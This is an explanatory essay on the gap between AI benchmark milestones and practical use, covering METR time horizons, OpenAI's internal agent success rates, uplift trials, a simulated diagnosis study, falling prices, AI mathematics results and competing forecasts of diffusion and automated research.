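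A model with a 50% success rate overall can have very different odds on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed third. But a company that learns which tasks the model always completes can delegate those with some confidence.

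Horizons have grown quickly since then. Metavert gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours at a 50% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

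The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

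### The same agents on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. Most jobs are messier. METR also points out that its professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so a "two-hour task" is what a new hire could do in two hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for work that the company's researchers delegate to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four to eight hours of work.

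Fitting METR's curve to those two rates for each month gives rough horizons for real work. The calculation treats the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| System and tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR's tasks | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, METR's tasks | 4.9 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's tasks | about 12 h | – |
| OpenAI's agents, real work, March 2026 | about 50 min | about 13 min |
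| OpenAI's agents, real work, October 2026 | about 2.2 h | about 16 min |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For example, if 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible for anyone, the October 80% figure would be about half an hour.

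The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) by comparing in-house results with the horizons that the same models' benchmark scores would predict. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Some of that gap probably comes from measuring tasks by how long they take a person, since a task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours in familiar code might take a new hire a day or more. This difference is unlikely to account for a factor of 33, though nobody seems to have measured it.

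The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The average could therefore rise without any improvement in the model if people changed what they delegate. If those were the only two kinds of task, increasing the share of checks from 10% to 39% would raise overall success from 30% to 46%. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, so some of the rise since March may reflect researchers learning what to delegate, which is useful but can raise the average only so far.

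AI models are also weak at judgement. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Training may partly explain this weakness, since reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

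### What have controlled trials found?

A success rate doesn't show how much time people save, because someone has to write the instructions, check the result and fix any failures. A randomised trial can count the time spent on that work.

METR ran the best-known randomized trial of how AI affects programmers' speed in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to current systems. The programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

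Such trials have since become hard to run. When METR tried again with newer tools, many programmers did not submit some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. This suggests that they found the tools valuable, but it also left the trial without many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

METR's newest trial avoids the problem by giving everybody AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model, which means giving a trained model further training. People using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast.

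That is a large gain between two models released within the same year, but it comes from a pilot with a single task. Performance on that task can be measured by time, and AI does best at this kind of work. The trial doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI. There is still no good current estimate of that difference for ordinary office work, and as the tools improve, fewer people are likely to agree to work without AI for comparison.

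### Diagnosis in a simulated clinic

Medicine is one example of the gap that can remain between a high score and practical use. Microsoft described its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* and published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

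This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because the system had to decide what to find out next. The emergency cases matter more for practical use than the famous ones. The lead of 33 percentage points on ordinary cases is harder to dismiss than the first result, which came from the kind of puzzling cases that journals print.

Even so, a simulated patient answers whatever the system asks, while a real one may be confused, leave out an embarrassing symptom or not come back for the second test. A clinician also notices things missing from the record, such as how a patient walks into the room. And generalists would normally refer a baffling case to a specialist, so 36% is probably lower than what a whole hospital achieves.

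Accuracy on hard cases also can't show how often a system would raise false alarms. Suppose a disease affects one patient in a thousand, and a system detects 83% of the cases but also wrongly suspects it in 5% of healthy people (a figure invented for this example). The system would raise about 60 false alarms for each patient it correctly identified, and each alarm might lead to a scan or a biopsy. The journal's cases always contain something unusual, so a system that suspects rare diseases too readily would lose little accuracy on them.

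The next step is a trial in working clinics that tracks patients' health as well as the diagnosis. It would be slow and expensive, but much less difficult than building a laser with a thousand times the gain. If the trial went well, thousands of hospitals could use the same system without anyone having to build a second one. Regulation, liability and the need to connect to patient records would probably determine how quickly they adopted it.

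### Copies, releases and prices

The argument that there is no long gap between an AI milestone and practical use starts from the fact that once a company has trained a model, another copy needs only computing power. By contrast, NIF's best shot used up its target, and the next shot needed another capsule of the same quality, which nobody could guarantee.

Improvements also arrive much faster in AI. Livermore's engineers worked for more than six years to get 8% more energy from their laser, and the upgrade to 2.6 MJ isn't due until 2032. Claude's 50% horizon more than doubled in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Companies sometimes set records with models the public can't use yet. Both the October 2026 manuscripts and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later came from internal models. But the delay before release is usually short. OpenAI's ten August results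 came from an unreleased version of Astra (Quanta Magazine, 2026), and by November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Prices then fall very quickly. For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* reports that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 but 0.04 cents within 18 months. Roodman and Bye estimate that DNA sequencing, the next fastest of the technologies they compared, became cheaper a quarter as fast.

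The price of reaching a given AI score falls fastest just after the score is first reached, by a factor of about 75 a year, and slows to a factor of about 4.7 a year two years later, possibly because companies can briefly charge extra for something no rival offers. An AI ability that is too expensive for most uses when it is announced may therefore be cheap within a year. The first fusion plant, by contrast, would have to survive years of high costs before it could benefit from any learning.

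However, a benchmark price leaves out some of the cost of real work. A reader called Mira commented under the article that open-ended work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and that she expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Suppose a job takes $100 of computing and $100 of a person's time to check. After a year in which computing becomes 13 times cheaper, the job costs about $108, a drop of less than half, and further cuts in the price of computing can save at most another $8. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors cover AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices.

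People may also use more AI as prices fall. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI. Few employers would pay that for an ordinary office worker, but OpenAI evidently finds it worthwhile. If prices keep falling at close to the recent rate, the same amount of work would cost under $200 a day a year later.

### Mathematics from 2025 to 2026

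A reader who has learned to discount fusion headlines could easily discount AI too much, and mathematics is the clearest example. High-school mathematics was still difficult for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's introduction to its set of unsolved problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

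It was reasonable to doubt that the medals showed practical use was near. Contest problems have known solutions, and contestants solve them in hours with familiar methods. A research problem may need a new idea and may have no solution. Someone who had followed fusion might have compared the medals to an early NIF record and expected another decade of work.

An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances in May 2026. By August, the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, had told Quanta Magazine that AI models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open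 problems as resolved within six months. That was more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

Forecasts from the months in between varied in accuracy. After the end of 2025, Epoch AI thought it likely that AI would soon solve problems no human had solved, and it was right. In an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, Epoch AI's researchers still discussed whether AI could ever solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The interview's title suggested that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged", or uneven, for a long time. That may still prove true, but the unevenness did not keep the hardest problems out of AI's reach.

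Cotra's forecast for software is a useful comparison because she gave numbers and follows the subject professionally. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Her estimate already allowed for growth somewhat above the long-run exponential trend, but by early March she thought it was far too low and guessed over 100 hours.

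AI advanced faster in mathematics than the fusion analogy would suggest because a computer can often check a proof, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal to train on. This advantage was visible in 2025, and it meant that the method behind the contest results could keep improving on harder problems. NIF's successors, by contrast, need better targets, lasers and chamber walls, and progress on one does little for the others.

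In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results and did not expect anyone to deploy the slightly faster Fourier transform soon. He had no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually have practical value once people understood them. Practical use has already arrived for research mathematicians, whose work is to produce theorems like these, but engineers may have to wait years.

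### Slow diffusion or a short wait?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, made the main case for a long gap between milestones and practical use in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing a method from building useful products and from diffusion, the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rebuilt them around the new source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Kapoor's view of open-ended work had not changed much by November 2026. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's new tasks.

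Others sharply shortened their forecasts in 2026. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason.

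The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind for a different reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Unless companies deliberately slow down, the group's forecasters now all expect that during 2027 an AI company will do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

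A result that was given a 4% chance beforehand justifies a large update if it is sound. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so part of the evidence is hidden, and METR did not run a controlled experiment. Its main measurement covers clearly defined tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the historical rate. Progress has probably accelerated, but outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration comes from AI, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to the rest of research.

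The two camps disagree less than their dates suggest, because Patel mostly forecasts what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast how people will use it. Both could be right for several years. They mainly disagree about whether very capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own use. That is most likely to happen first at AI companies, where staff write the software, understand its faults and need nobody's permission to adopt it. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although some of the ratings used in the estimate came from Claude itself. Hospitals have to deal with regulators, older computers and patients who can sue, and a better model doesn't directly change any of these.

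OpenAI's success rates offer one test of the two views, since they support either one depending on which trend is extended. If the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks keep growing as they did from March to October 2026, agents will complete 80% of those tasks by about August 2027. But the rough 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, grew much more slowly, from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months. If that pace continues, agents won't reach 80% on the longer tasks until about 2032. A success rate on those tasks well above 60% in mid-2027, with the mix of tasks held fixed, would favour the shorter forecast, while a rate still near 50% despite rising benchmark scores would favour Naam's.

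Evidence from outside the AI companies would be more directly relevant to diffusion. A trial could randomly give some hospital departments or accounting firms access to agents, then measure errors and time spent checking work over a year to see whether the gains persist in ordinary working conditions. Repeating METR's assessment at more than one company, and publishing the key data, would provide the most useful evidence about the forecasts of automated research. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods put fully automated research between early 2027 and mid-2028, so its forecast can be clearly tested long before anyone expects a laser fusion plant.
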